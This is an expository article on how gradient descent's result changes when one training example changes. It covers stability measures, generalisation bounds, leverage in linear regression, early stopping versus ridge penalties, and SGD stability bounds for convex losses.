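# How small changes to training data change the model that gradient descent finds

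## The question and how the change is measured

Gradient descent is the procedure that fits most modern machine-learning models to data. It starts with initial values for the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, and changes them a little at a time to reduce the model's error on a set of training examples. The procedure is stable to the extent that its result stays the same when that set changes slightly. Statisticians began studying stability in the 1970s because it is linked to prediction. A model that hardly depends on any single training example does about as well, on average, on new data as on its training data. Stability is also closely related to differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much the output of a randomised procedure can reveal about one person's record.

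The basic comparison is between two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same random choices. Their datasets, S and S′, each hold n examples and differ in only one position, where S has the example z and S′ has z′. We call such datasets twin datasets and the runs on them twin runs. The question is how far apart the two runs' weights are after T steps.

### Training, one step at a time

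A training example is one item of data, such as a photograph with its label or the description of a house with its sale price. The loss f(w; z) measures how badly the model with weights w does on the example z. For a model that predicts prices, it could be the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. The training loss is the average of f(w; z) over the n examples in the dataset. The test loss is the expected value of f(w; z) on a fresh example from the same source.

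The gradient ∇f(w; z) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the opposite way:

new w = w − α∇f(w; z)

where the step size α sets how far. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all n examples before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only one randomly chosen example per step, or a small batch of them, which makes each step far cheaper. Some versions of SGD choose afresh at every step, while others shuffle the dataset and go through it in the shuffled order. One pass over the data is an epoch, so with 50,000 examples and one example per step an epoch takes 50,000 steps.

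How the runs behave depends a great deal on the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. A convex loss never curves downward: its graph is a bowl, perhaps with a flat bottom, and every tangent lies on or below it. A γ-strongly convex loss curves upward by at least γ in every direction, which in symbols reads

f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (γ/2)‖u − v‖²

for all weights u and v. Plain convexity is the same condition with γ = 0. The losses of neural networks are not convex. They have ridges, and two weight vectors that start close together on opposite sides of a ridge can roll down into different valleys.

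Two more constants limit how steep the loss is and how quickly its gradient changes. An L-Lipschitz loss has no gradient longer than L, so one example can move the weights by at most αL in one step. A β-smooth loss has a gradient that changes by at most β times the distance moved, which rules out corners. A γ-strongly convex loss keeps getting steeper away from its minimum, so it can be L-Lipschitz only if the weights are confined to a bounded region.

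### Why the runs share their random choices

The initial weights of a neural network and the order of its training examples are usually random. If the two runs differed in these as well as in one example, the distance between their final weights would combine the effect of the example with the effect of the randomness, and we could not separate the two.

Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005) made this explicit in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*. They put all of an algorithm's randomness into one object r, which does not depend on the data, and compare the results of training on two datasets with the same r. In one of their examples, a network with k weights, r is the list of k random initial values. Michael Kearns and Dana Ron had earlier drawn new randomness for each comparison, and Elisseeff and colleagues object that this adds instability unrelated to the data. Replacing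 an example instead of deleting it also helps, because both datasets keep the same size and the same sequence of positions makes sense in both runs. For deletions, Elisseeff and colleagues leave an empty slot that the algorithm skips.

Twin runs measure only sensitivity to the data, so a small distance between them does not imply that retraining the model with a new random seed will give similar weights.

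### Four measures of the change

Write w_t for the weights of the run on S after t steps and v_t for those of the run on S′. The parameter distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between them:

d_t = ‖w_t − v_t‖

It starts at d_0 = 0 and stays there until the runs first use the position in which their datasets differ.

Argument stability is the largest expected value of d_T over all pairs of twin datasets, where the expectation is over the shared random choices. *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity* (2017) introduced the term to describe a distance between the learned functions. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to weights and notes that earlier proofs had used it without naming it. The formula in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) shows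 the shared randomness explicitly, using the same random variable U in both runs.

Uniform stability measures the change in loss rather than in weights. It is the smallest number ε such that, for every pair of twin datasets and every example z, the expected difference f(w_T; z) − f(v_T; z) is at most ε. The example z may be the one that changed, another training example, or one that neither run used.

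A bound on the weights gives a bound on the losses in one line. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, then

|f(w_T; z) − f(v_T; z)| ≤ L‖w_T − v_T‖ = L·d_T

for every z. Taking expectations on both sides shows that uniform stability is at most L times argument stability. If L is 2 and the expected distance never exceeds 0.01, no example's expected loss can change by more than 0.02.

The expected difference of two losses is the difference of their expectations, so the value of ε does not depend on whether the runs share their randomness, although the expected distance between the two models does. For uniform stability, sharing the random choices is therefore a proof technique. Any way of pairing the runs gives a valid bound, and using the same random choices in both usually gives a much tighter one than leaving them independent.

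Although a small distance between two models' weights implies similar outputs, a large distance doesn't imply different ones, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, consider a network with two weights, a and b, that turns an input x into a·max(0, bx). The output is 4·max(0, x) both when a = 1 and b = 4 and when a = 4 and b = 1. These two settings are more than 4 units apart in weight space, but they agree on every input, so any loss computed from the output is the same for both. Larger networks have many more such cases. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for instance, changes the weights but not the function. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, accordingly call slow growth of the parameter distance a strictly stronger property than stability requires.

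On-average stability measures the expected change in loss on a replacement example when it enters the dataset, rather than the worst case. The n original examples and the replacement all come from the data distribution. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, discuss both this notion and a uniform one, and warn that the many definitions in the literature are not always comparable. The average and worst case can differ widely. Suppose a model is the mean of n numbers, nearly all of which lie between 0 and 1, though values up to 1,000 are possible. A typical replacement moves the mean by less than 1/n, but the worst one moves it by 1,000/n. The worst case matters more when someone chooses the replacement to influence the model, since they will not pick a typical example.

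### The recursion

One can bound the parameter distance by tracking how it changes at each step. Let G(w) = w − α∇f(w; z) be the update on example z with step size α. Its expansion factor η is the largest factor by which G can multiply the distance between two weight vectors.

If both runs use the same example at step t, both apply the same G, and d_{t+1} is at most η·d_t. The distance can still grow, because the runs have different parameters and the gradient may differ between them.

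If the step uses the position in which the datasets differ, one run applies G, with z, and the other applies G′, with z′. Insert the point G(v_t), which is where the run on S′ would have gone had it used z. The triangle inequality gives

‖G(w_t) − G′(v_t)‖ ≤ ‖G(w_t) − G(v_t)‖ + ‖G(v_t) − G′(v_t)‖

The first term on the right is at most η·d_t. The other compares two steps from the same starting point, each of length at most αL, so it is at most 2αL. When η is larger than 1 there is a cheaper route: each run moves by at most αL, so the distance cannot rise by more than 2αL in total. Putting these together, as Hardt and colleagues do in their growth recursion:

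- same example: d_{t+1} ≤ η·d_t
- differing example: d_{t+1} ≤ min(η, 1)·d_t + 2αL

The term 2αL bounds the direct effect of the changed example. In SGD with one uniformly drawn example per step, each step uses the changed example with probability 1/n, and the full term applies when it does. In full-batch gradient descent, every step uses the changed example, but averaging divides its effect by n, so d_{t+1} ≤ η·d_t + 2αL/n, where η is now the factor for the averaged update. In both cases, the bound on the direct effect averages 2αL/n per step.

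What happens afterwards depends on η. Hardt and colleagues give the following factors for smooth losses, except for a detail in the strongly convex case.

| Loss, β-smooth in every row | Condition on the step size | Expansion factor η |
|---|---|---|
| No further assumption | none | 1 + αβ |
| Convex | α ≤ 2/β | 1 |
| γ-strongly convex | α ≤ 1/β | 1 − αγ |
| No further assumption, with weight decay μ | α ≤ 1/μ | 1 + α(β − μ) |

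Weight decay, in the last row, shrinks all weights by the factor 1 − αμ at every step.

A model with a single weight shows where the numbers come from. If the loss has constant curvature h, the slopes at w and v differ by h(w − v), and a gradient step multiplies the difference between the two weights by 1 − αh. Smoothness alone allows any h from −β to β, and the multiplier is largest, at 1 + αβ, when the loss curves downward with h = −β. Convexity restricts h to the range from 0 to β, so the multiplier lies between 1 − αβ and 1, and its absolute value is at most 1 if α is at most 2/β. With a larger α, the runs can overshoot the minimum and land further apart than before. With strong convexity, h is at least γ, and for α up to 1/β the multiplier lies between 0 and 1 − αγ.

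With many weights the general case is another triangle inequality: the old distance, plus α times a difference of gradients that smoothness caps at β times the old distance. The convex case needs one standard fact. For a convex β-smooth loss, if g denotes the difference ∇f(w) − ∇f(v), then ⟨g, w − v⟩ is at least ‖g‖²/β. Expanding the square,

‖G(w) − G(v)‖² = ‖w − v‖² − 2α⟨g, w − v⟩ + α²‖g‖² ≤ ‖w − v‖² − (2α/β − α²)‖g‖²

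and the bracket is never negative when α ≤ 2/β.

The detail in the strongly convex case is that the general lemma of Hardt and colleagues has the weaker factor 1 − αβγ/(β + γ), while the proof of their theorem uses 1 − αγ. The stronger factor is correct, and a short argument gives it. Write f(w) as φ(w) + (γ/2)‖w‖². What remains in φ is still convex, and it is (β − γ)-smooth. A gradient step on f is then the same as a gradient step on φ with step size α/(1 − αγ), followed by multiplication of the result by 1 − αγ. For α below 1/β the step on φ is short enough to have expansion factor 1, so only the multiplication is left. (At α = 1/β the argument also works, except when γ = β, and there every starting point lands on the minimum in a single step.)

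Any difference that the changed example adds at one step is multiplied by the factors for all later steps. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 1.01 multiplies an early difference by about 21,000, a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a factor of 0.99 reduces it to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size. These are upper bounds. The first is often very loose, because it assumes that the two runs are on opposite sides of the sharpest possible hill at every step, and real networks diverge far more slowly.

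### From stability to test loss

Interest in this question began with the practical problem of estimating a classifier's error rate without spare data to test it on. A natural method is to delete one example, classify it using the others, repeat this for every example and count the mistakes. In 1978 Rogers and Wagner, in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied this leave-one-out estimate for rules that classify a case using only its k nearest examples. They proved that the mean-square difference between the estimate and the true error rate is at most a constant divided by n, the number of examples, whatever the distribution of the data.

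Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, explained why a year later. They showed that, for any rule that ignores the order of the examples, the mean-square difference is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that deleting one example changes the decision on a new case. For a rule with k neighbours, that probability is at most k/n, since a deleted example matters only if it was among the k nearest. Their companion paper, *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* (1979), cites a bound of (1 + 6k)/n. With 5 neighbours and 10,000 examples, the cited bound is 0.0031, or a root-mean-square error of under six percentage points.

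*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced uniform stability and proved it for several regularised methods, including ridge regression. These methods penalise large weights or complicated functions. Its definition involves deleting an example, whereas twin datasets replace one. The difference is minor, because replacing an example amounts to deleting the old one and adding the new one, so a bound of ε for deletions gives at most 2ε for replacements. The definition covered only algorithms without randomness, and Hardt and colleagues later extended it to randomised algorithms, SGD in particular.

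The central result is that uniform stability bounds the expected gap between training loss and test loss. The proof only requires relabeling examples. The dataset S contains n examples z_1, …, z_n, and z′_1, …, z′_n are n further examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. A(S) denotes the weights that training on S produces, and S^(i) denotes S with z_i replaced by z′_i.

1. The example z′_i played no part in the training on S, so the expected value of f(A(S); z′_i) is the expected test loss.
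2. The expected training loss is the average over i of the expected value of f(A(S); z_i). Since z_i and z′_i come from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no expectation, and the average equals that of f(A(S^(i)); z′_i).
3. The expected gap, test loss minus training loss, is therefore the average over i of the expected value of f(A(S); z′_i) − f(A(S^(i)); z′_i).
4. S and S^(i) are twin datasets, so each of these terms is at most ε in size, and so is their average.

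In step 3, the expected gap equals the algorithm's on-average stability, up to sign. Bousquet and Elisseeff state this equality as a lemma. Uniform stability is used only in the last step, as a worst-case bound on that average.

Stability is evidence of a low test loss only when the training loss is also low. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same weights has ε = 0 and an expected gap of zero between training and test loss, but it learns nothing.

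The theorem also covers only the average over possible datasets, while anyone who trains a model has just one. Bousquet and Elisseeff gave a bound that holds with high probability over the draw of the dataset, but its stability term was of order ε√n. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that term is of order 1, so the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. Later work by Vitaly Feldman, Jan Vondrák and others reduced the term to ε·log n at a fixed level of confidence. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the remaining log n for bounded losses and proved that the resulting bound is the best possible in the worst case, up to constant factors. This tail bound applies to deterministic algorithms; for randomised ones, the paper bounds the root-mean-square gap over the random seed.

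### Changing k examples

If the datasets differ in k positions, changing the examples one at a time gives a chain of datasets from S to S′ in which each neighbouring pair are twins. Suppose we train a model on each dataset in the chain, with the same initial weights and random choices. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the first and last models is at most the sum of the k distances between neighbouring models, so its expected value is at most k times the argument stability. Similarly, the expected loss on any given example changes by at most kε. With ε = 0.001, replacing 50 examples changes it by at most 0.05.

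The argument relies on the worst case in the definitions. Suppose a dataset contains two near-identical copies of an unusual photograph. Replacing either copy alone does almost nothing, because the model can still learn the same thing from the other, but replacing both may completely change its answer on that photograph. The joint effect is then far larger than the sum of the two effects measured separately on the original dataset. The bound still holds because the chain passes through a dataset with only one copy left, and uniform stability has to cover the large change from replacing that copy. Effects of single examples measured on one particular dataset lack this worst-case guarantee, so they cannot simply be multiplied by k.

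## Linear regression: one changed label followed exactly

The expansion factors of the previous section only limit how far apart twin runs can end up. For linear regression trained by full-batch gradient descent, we can compute the distance itself. The model predicts a label y from an input x, which is a list of numbers, as the weighted sum x·w. The training loss is

(1/2n) Σ (x_j·w − y_j)²

where the sum runs over the n examples. In a model of house prices, x_j could hold the floor area and age of house j, and y_j its sale price. Suppose that the twin datasets have the same inputs and differ in one label, which is y_i in S and y_i + c in S′, perhaps because someone mistyped a price.

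### The difference between the runs

The gradient of this loss is Hw − b, where H is the average of the matrices x_j x_jᵀ and b is the average of the vectors y_j x_j. The two runs therefore follow the updates

- on S: w_{t+1} = (I − αH)w_t + αb
- on S′: v_{t+1} = (I − αH)v_t + αb + (α/n)c·x_i

Both contain the same H, because H depends only on the inputs. Subtracting the first from the second, with D_t = v_t − w_t, gives

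D_{t+1} = (I − αH)D_t + (α/n)c·x_i

with D_0 = 0. The parameter distance d_t is the length of D_t. The initial weights have cancelled, and so have all the labels. It makes no difference to D_t whether the old label was accurate or wildly wrong, only how much it changed. The direct effect of the changed label is also the same at every step.

To solve the recursion, take a direction u of length 1 that H stretches without turning (an eigenvector). The stretching factor λ is the curvature of the loss along u, and it equals the average of (x_j·u)² over the examples. An average of squares is never negative, so this loss has none of the directions of negative curvature in which non-convex losses can drive runs apart. Suppose that x_i has component 1 along u. Each step multiplies the difference along u by 1 − αλ and then adds αc/n, so after T steps it is a geometric series:

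(αc/n)(1 + (1 − αλ) + … + (1 − αλ)^(T−1)) = (c/n)(1 − (1 − αλ)^T)/λ

As long as α is below 2/λ, the power goes to zero and the change converges to c/(nλ). If the component of x_i is a instead of 1, the change is a times as large.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) gives the exact weights after any number of steps, for any starting point and any sequence of step sizes. When the step size varies, (1 − αλ)^T becomes the product of the factors 1 − α_tλ. Each direction still changes independently.

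### A worked example

Take n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and c = 1. The table shows the change in the weight along u for three curvatures.

| Steps T | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first step adds αc/n = 0.0001 to the change in each direction, whatever the curvature. The change keeps growing at about that rate for roughly 1/(αλ) steps, which is 10 steps in the steepest direction and 10,000 in the flattest, and then levels off. A bound that uses only convexity has expansion factor 1, so it grows by 0.0001 per step without levelling off and reaches 10 after 100,000 steps.

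The curvature λ is the average of (x_j·u)² over the n = 1,000 inputs, and x_i alone contributes 1/n = 0.001 to it. If λ is exactly 0.001, every other input must have component 0 along u. Only the label of x_i then affects the weight in this direction, so the weight moves by the full c. If λ = 1, the squared components of all the inputs add up to 1,000, of which x_i contributes 1, so the weight moves by only c/1,000.

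The effects of changing several labels add up. If two examples both have component 1 along u and no other example has a component along u, then λ = 2/n. Changing either label by c eventually moves the weight by c/2, and changing both moves it by c. The effects of replacing the duplicate photographs in the previous section did not add up, because replacing a photograph changes an input and therefore H.

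### Leverage

Statisticians call the same effect leverage. The leverage of example i is the amount by which the model's prediction on x_i changes when the label y_i rises by 1, once the model has reached the least-squares solution. If x_i has component a_k along a direction of curvature λ_k, raising the label by 1 moves the weight there by a_k/(nλ_k). That moves the prediction on x_i by a_k times as much, so

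leverage of example i = Σ a_k²/(nλ_k)

where the sum runs over the directions. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, showed how to use it to find examples that deserve a second look. Leverage always lies between 0 and 1. If no input feature is redundant, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of weights p, so their average is p/n, and Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying attention to any above 2p/n. At leverage 1 the model fits the label exactly, whatever it is. In their words, it "dedicates a parameter to this particular observation". The direction with λ = 1/n in the worked example is such a case.

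Their example has ten wooden beams, whose strength the model predicts from specific gravity and moisture content. The model has three weights, including a constant term, so the average leverage is 3/10, or 0.3. Beam 4 has leverage 0.604 because its combination of measurements is unusual, although neither measurement is extreme. Recording its strength as one unit higher would raise its predicted strength by 0.604 and lower beam 1's by 0.274. Beam 6, in the middle of the data, has leverage 0.148.

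High leverage makes an example potentially influential, but the effect of deleting it also depends on its residual, the label minus the prediction. Deletion changes the prediction on that example by (leverage × residual)/(1 − leverage) in size. Beam 6 has the largest residual of all, 0.450, and deleting it changes its own prediction by only 0.078. Beam 4 has a residual of −0.167, and deleting it causes a change of 0.256. (The influence function extends this kind of calculation to models that have no exact formula.)

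Under gradient descent, an example gains leverage gradually. When training starts from zero weights, the predictions on the training inputs after T steps are a fixed linear function of the labels. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) uses this fact. Each term of the sum above is then multiplied by 1 − (1 − αλ_k)^T. In the flattest direction of the worked example, x_i has leverage 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 10,000.

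### Early stopping and a ridge penalty

Stopping early therefore limits how much one label can change the model. For α up to 1/λ, 1 − (1 − αλ)^T is at most αλT and at most 1, so the change along u is at most the smaller of αTc/n and c/(nλ). The first limit doesn't depend on λ, so it holds however flat the loss is along u.

A ridge penalty adds (μ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. Its gradient is μw, which makes it the same as the weight decay of the previous section. It raises the curvature in every direction by μ, and the formula becomes

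(c/n)(1 − (1 − α(λ + μ))^T)/(λ + μ)

which settles at c/(n(λ + μ)) and can never settle above c/(nμ). With μ = 0.01, the final change in the flattest direction of the example falls from 1 to 0.091. In the steepest it hardly moves, from 0.001 to 0.00099.

The two limits, αTc/n and c/(nμ), agree when μ = 1/(αT). *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) uses this match to compare the methods when the steps are very small. Stopping after 10,000 steps corresponds to μ = 0.001, and in the flattest direction the changes are 0.63 with early stopping and 0.5 with the penalty. For very small steps, the change with early stopping is always between 1 and 1.3 times the change with the matching ridge penalty.

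Both methods also slow or prevent the learning of real patterns in flat directions. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge weights. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that, for data that really follow a linear model, early stopping is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor in excess test loss, and that on some problems it is far better than even the best ridge penalty. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) concludes that, in its high-dimensional setting, the best ridge penalty can come close to the lowest achievable error but the best stopping time cannot. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues disregard constant factors.

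A penalty also limits how far the solution can move when all the labels have small errors. If no error exceeds ε, the ridge solution moves by at most ε/(2√μ), whatever the inputs are. For fixed inputs, Rudin (2005) proved in *Stability Analysis for Regularized Least Squares Regression* that the solution converges to the noise-free one as the noise and the penalty both go to zero, provided that the noise shrinks faster than the square root of the penalty.

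### The worst case with a penalty

Uniform stability must hold for all twin datasets, including those in which x_i is the only input with a component in some direction. Without a penalty, changing one label can then move a weight by the full c, however large n is. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore warn that methods that only minimise the training loss are not stable in their sense, which requires the change to fall as 1/n.

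For methods with a penalty they proved that it does. Suppose that a linear model has a convex, L-Lipschitz loss, and that training finds the exact minimum of the average loss plus (μ/2)‖w‖². In the notation used here, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that deleting one example moves the weights by at most L/(μn) and changes the loss on any example by at most L²/(μn). Replacing an example at most doubles both figures. If the loss has a gradient everywhere, the result for replacement takes three steps:

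1. At the minimum for S, the gradient of the penalised loss for S is zero. The penalised loss for S′ differs from it in one example out of n, so its gradient at the same point has length at most 2L/n.
2. The penalised loss for S′ is μ-strongly convex. At distance d from its own minimum, its gradient therefore has length at least μd.
3. Hence μd ≤ 2L/n, and the two minima are at most 2L/(μn) apart.

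With L = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this distance is at most 0.2. Ten times as much data lowers the bound to 0.02, while a penalty ten times smaller raises it to 2. If the penalty shrinks as fast as 1/n, more data does not lower the bound.

For labels between 0 and B and inputs of length at most R, Bousquet and Elisseeff give 2R²B²/(μn) as the largest change in squared error from removing one example. Their calculation takes 2B as the steepest slope of the squared error. This is correct only if the predictions also stay between 0 and B, because the slope increases without limit as the error grows.

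Well-spread inputs can stabilize training much as a penalty does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, considered linear models trained by SGD on data for which the smallest nonzero curvature of H is typically not close to zero. They proved that on-average stability for such data is of order 1/n, however long training lasts, even with a penalty as small as order 1/n⁴. Inputs from a spherical Gaussian distribution in more than ten dimensions meet this curvature condition once n is at least twice the dimension. But the theorem also requires a step size no larger than a constant times the penalty, so with a penalty this small it covers only extremely slow training.

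### When the input changes too

Now replace the whole example, so that S has (x_i, y_i) and S′ has (x_i′, y_i′). The average of x xᵀ now differs between the runs. Calling it H′ for S′ and subtracting the updates as before gives

D_{t+1} = (I − αH′)D_t + (α/n)[x_i′(y_i′ − x_i′·w_t) − x_i(y_i − x_i·w_t)]

The term in square brackets is no longer constant, because it contains the residuals of both examples at the current weights w_t, which depend on the initial weights and on all the other labels.

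The gap between the two runs can depend on where they start. Suppose again that x_i is the only example in S with a component along u, that this component is 1, and that x_i′ has component 0 there. The run on S′ then never changes its weight along u, while the run on S moves that weight from the same starting value towards y_i. With y_i = 1 and the earlier values of n and α, the weights along u are 0.63 apart after 10,000 steps if both runs start at 0, and 2.5 apart if both start at 5. They never separate if both start at 1. If instead every direction has positive curvature in both datasets, the effect of the starting point eventually fades in both runs, provided the step size is small enough.

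Even a small change to an input can have a larger effect than a similar change to a label. Shift x_i by δ along a direction u of curvature λ, and let r be the example's residual. To first order in δ, the added term is

(α/n)[δr·u − δ(u·w_t)·x_i]

The second part acts exactly like a label change of −δ(u·w_t). The first part changes the weights along u even if x_i had no component in that direction. A label change of c can act only through the component of x_i along u, which is at most √(nλ), so it moves the final weight by at most c/√(nλ). The first part moves it by about δr/(nλ), which is much larger when the direction is flat and the residual r is not small. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.00001, changing the label by 0.01 moves the weight by at most 0.1, while shifting the input by 0.01 moves it by about 1 if the residual is 1.

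Numerical analysts express this through the condition number of the inputs, the square root of the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. According to *Make the most of what you have* (2025), an analysis by Golub and Wilkinson implies that errors in the solution scale with the condition number when the residual is small and with its square when the residual is large. *Solution of Least Squares Problems with Randomized Preconditioned Normal Equations* (2025) leaves label errors out of its perturbation bound on the grounds that input errors tend to matter much more.

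Deleting an example also changes the inputs, but we can rewrite it as a sequence of label changes. Patil and colleagues keep x_i in the dataset and, at every step, set its label to the current prediction of the run without it. The residual is then zero, so the example contributes nothing to the gradient, as if it were absent. For ridge regression, one label change is enough, because only the final minimum matters. We therefore don't need to retrain to find the residual that example i would have if the model had never seen it. It is the example's ordinary residual divided by 1 minus its leverage.

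The shortcut fails for early-stopped gradient descent because the label has to change at every step. This failure also affects generalised cross-validation, a quick estimate of test error that replaces each example's leverage in the shortcut with the average leverage. In an experiment with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, Patil and colleagues found that this estimate moved far from the true error as training went on, while estimates from actually leaving out each example in turn stayed accurate.

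## Stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses

Linear regression is unusual because we can write down the exact difference between twin runs. Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label, has no such formula because the curvature of its loss changes with the weights. For an input x and a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y x·w)). It is convex and, if no input is longer than 1, L-Lipschitz with L = 1 and β-smooth with β = 1/4. Hardt and colleagues proved that properties like these are enough to limit how far apart twin runs of SGD can end up, whatever the data.

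### Why a gradient step does not push two points apart

As the first section showed, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss cannot increase the distance between two weight vectors w and v if α is at most 2/β. Part of the step pulls the points together and part of it shifts them sideways, and the pull is strong enough to compensate because ⟨g, w − v⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β, where g = ∇f(w) − ∇f(v). The first section used this inequality without proof. It follows from convexity and smoothness in three steps:

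1. Subtract a linear function from f to get φ(u) = f(u) − ⟨∇f(v), u⟩. This φ is still convex and β-smooth. Its gradient is zero at v, so v is a minimum of φ, and its gradient at w is g.
2. A gradient step of size 1/β from w lowers a β-smooth function by at least ‖g‖²/(2β). Since φ cannot fall below its minimum, φ(w) − φ(v) is at least ‖g‖²/(2β).
3. The same argument with w and v exchanged gives a second inequality of this kind. When we add the two, the values of f cancel, and what remains is ⟨g, w − v⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β.

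For logistic regression with inputs no longer than 1, the limit of 2/β allows any step size up to 8.

SGD steps on one example at a time, so the loss on every example has to be convex and smooth, not just the average loss. If a convex loss has corners, the same step can push two runs apart, as the next section shows.

### The bound for convex losses

With an expansion factor of 1, the recursion from the first section implies that the distance can grow only when SGD draws the differing example, and then by at most 2α_tL, where α_t is the step size at step t. SGD draws that example with probability 1/n, regardless of the runs' current weights, so the expected distance grows by at most 2α_tL/n at step t. Summing over T steps bounds the expected distance by (2L/n)Σα_t. Multiplying by L gives a uniform stability of at most (2L²/n)Σα_t.

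With n = 50,000, L = 1 and α = 0.01, the expected distance is at most 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten. Because L = 1, the expected loss on any example changes by at most the same amounts. The bound does not depend on the number of weights.

The proof also covers SGD that shuffles the data, where it gives a slightly stronger result. Each epoch uses the differing position exactly once, so the distance between the two models after one epoch is at most 0.02 for every order of the examples. With independent draws, the number of uses varies, and there is a 37% chance that the first epoch never uses the differing position and leaves the two models identical.

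Using batches does not change the bound on expected growth per step. A batch of b examples includes the differing one with probability b/n, and averaging divides its effect by b, so the expected growth is at most 2αL/n. But an epoch has only n/b steps. With batches of 100 and the same step size, the bound after one epoch falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, although the model has moved much less.

### Strong convexity stops the growth

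A γ-strongly convex loss pulls the runs together at every step. For α up to 1/β the expansion factor is 1 − αγ, so the expected distance satisfies

E d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αγ)·E d_t + 2αL/n

The pull is proportional to the distance, while the direct effect stays the same. The bound settles where the two balance, at αγd = 2αL/n, which gives d = 2L/(γn). After T steps from a common start it is

(2L/(γn))·(1 − (1 − αγ)^T)

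so it never exceeds 2L/(γn), however long training lasts. The step size affects how quickly the bound approaches this limit but not the limit itself. With γ = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, the limit is 0.004.

| Steps | Epochs | Bound, convex | Bound, strongly convex with γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
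| 5,000,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.004 |

These are averages over the random draws. A single use of the differing example can still put the runs 0.02 apart. The next use comes 50,000 steps later on average. Over that many steps, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 150 and averages about 0.004.

A strongly convex loss has unbounded gradients, so Hardt and colleagues confine the weights to a bounded convex region. Whenever a step takes the weights outside the region, they move them to the nearest point in it. This projection never increases the distance between two points. If the strong convexity comes from a ridge penalty, the projection is unnecessary. The penalty's gradient depends only on the weights, so it cancels when we compare the steps that two different examples cause from the same starting point. L then has to bound only the gradient of the original loss. With a penalty of strength μ, the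 resulting bound is 2L/(μn), the same bound that Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument gives for the exact minimum.

Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result for the decreasing step sizes α_t = 1/(γt). The first β/γ of these steps are too long for the contraction argument, but the probability that SGD draws the differing example during them is at most β/(γn). If it does, the loss on any example changes by at most M, its largest possible value. The uniform stability is therefore at most (2L² + βM)/(γn), which again does not depend on T.

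### Why the bounds cannot be improved

Zhang and colleagues showed that no better proof could lower these bounds by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. They used quadratic losses of the form

f(w; z) = ½wᵀAw − y x·w

in which every example has the same matrix A, and hence the same curvature. For the convex case, choose A so that the loss has zero curvature along some direction v of length 1. The differing example has input v in S and −v in S′, with label ½ in both, and all other inputs are perpendicular to v. Each use of the differing example then moves one run by α/2 along v and the other by α/2 the opposite way. No other example ever moves either run along v, so nothing brings them back together, and the expected distance is exactly (1/n)Σα_t. To keep the gradients bounded, Zhang and colleagues replace the quadratic part by one that grows linearly outside the region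 that the runs visit.

They obtain a lower bound of (L/(2n))Σα_t for uniform stability. It depends on n and the step sizes in the same way as the upper bound, and for L of order 1 the two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

A linear loss shows that the constant in the bound cannot be improved. If the slope along v is −L for z and +L for z′, each use of the differing example moves the runs exactly 2αL further apart. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, point out that a linear loss also attains the corresponding bound for full-batch gradient descent, 2αL²T/n. Linear losses have no minimum, but a smoothed absolute value whose minimum is far enough away behaves the same way for any given number of steps.

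For the strongly convex case, Zhang and colleagues choose A so that its smallest curvature, γ, is along v. Each use of the differing example again adds α to the distance, but every step now also multiplies the distance by 1 − αγ, so the expected distance approaches 1/(γn). They do the calculation for γ = β/2 and α = 1/(2β) and conclude that uniform stability is at least 1/(16γn). The same calculation works for smaller γ.

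In all of these constructions, one of the n examples is the only one that affects the weights along some direction, much like an example with leverage 1 in linear regression. Real data are seldom so extreme, so measured distances can be far smaller than the bounds.

### Fitting the data and staying stable

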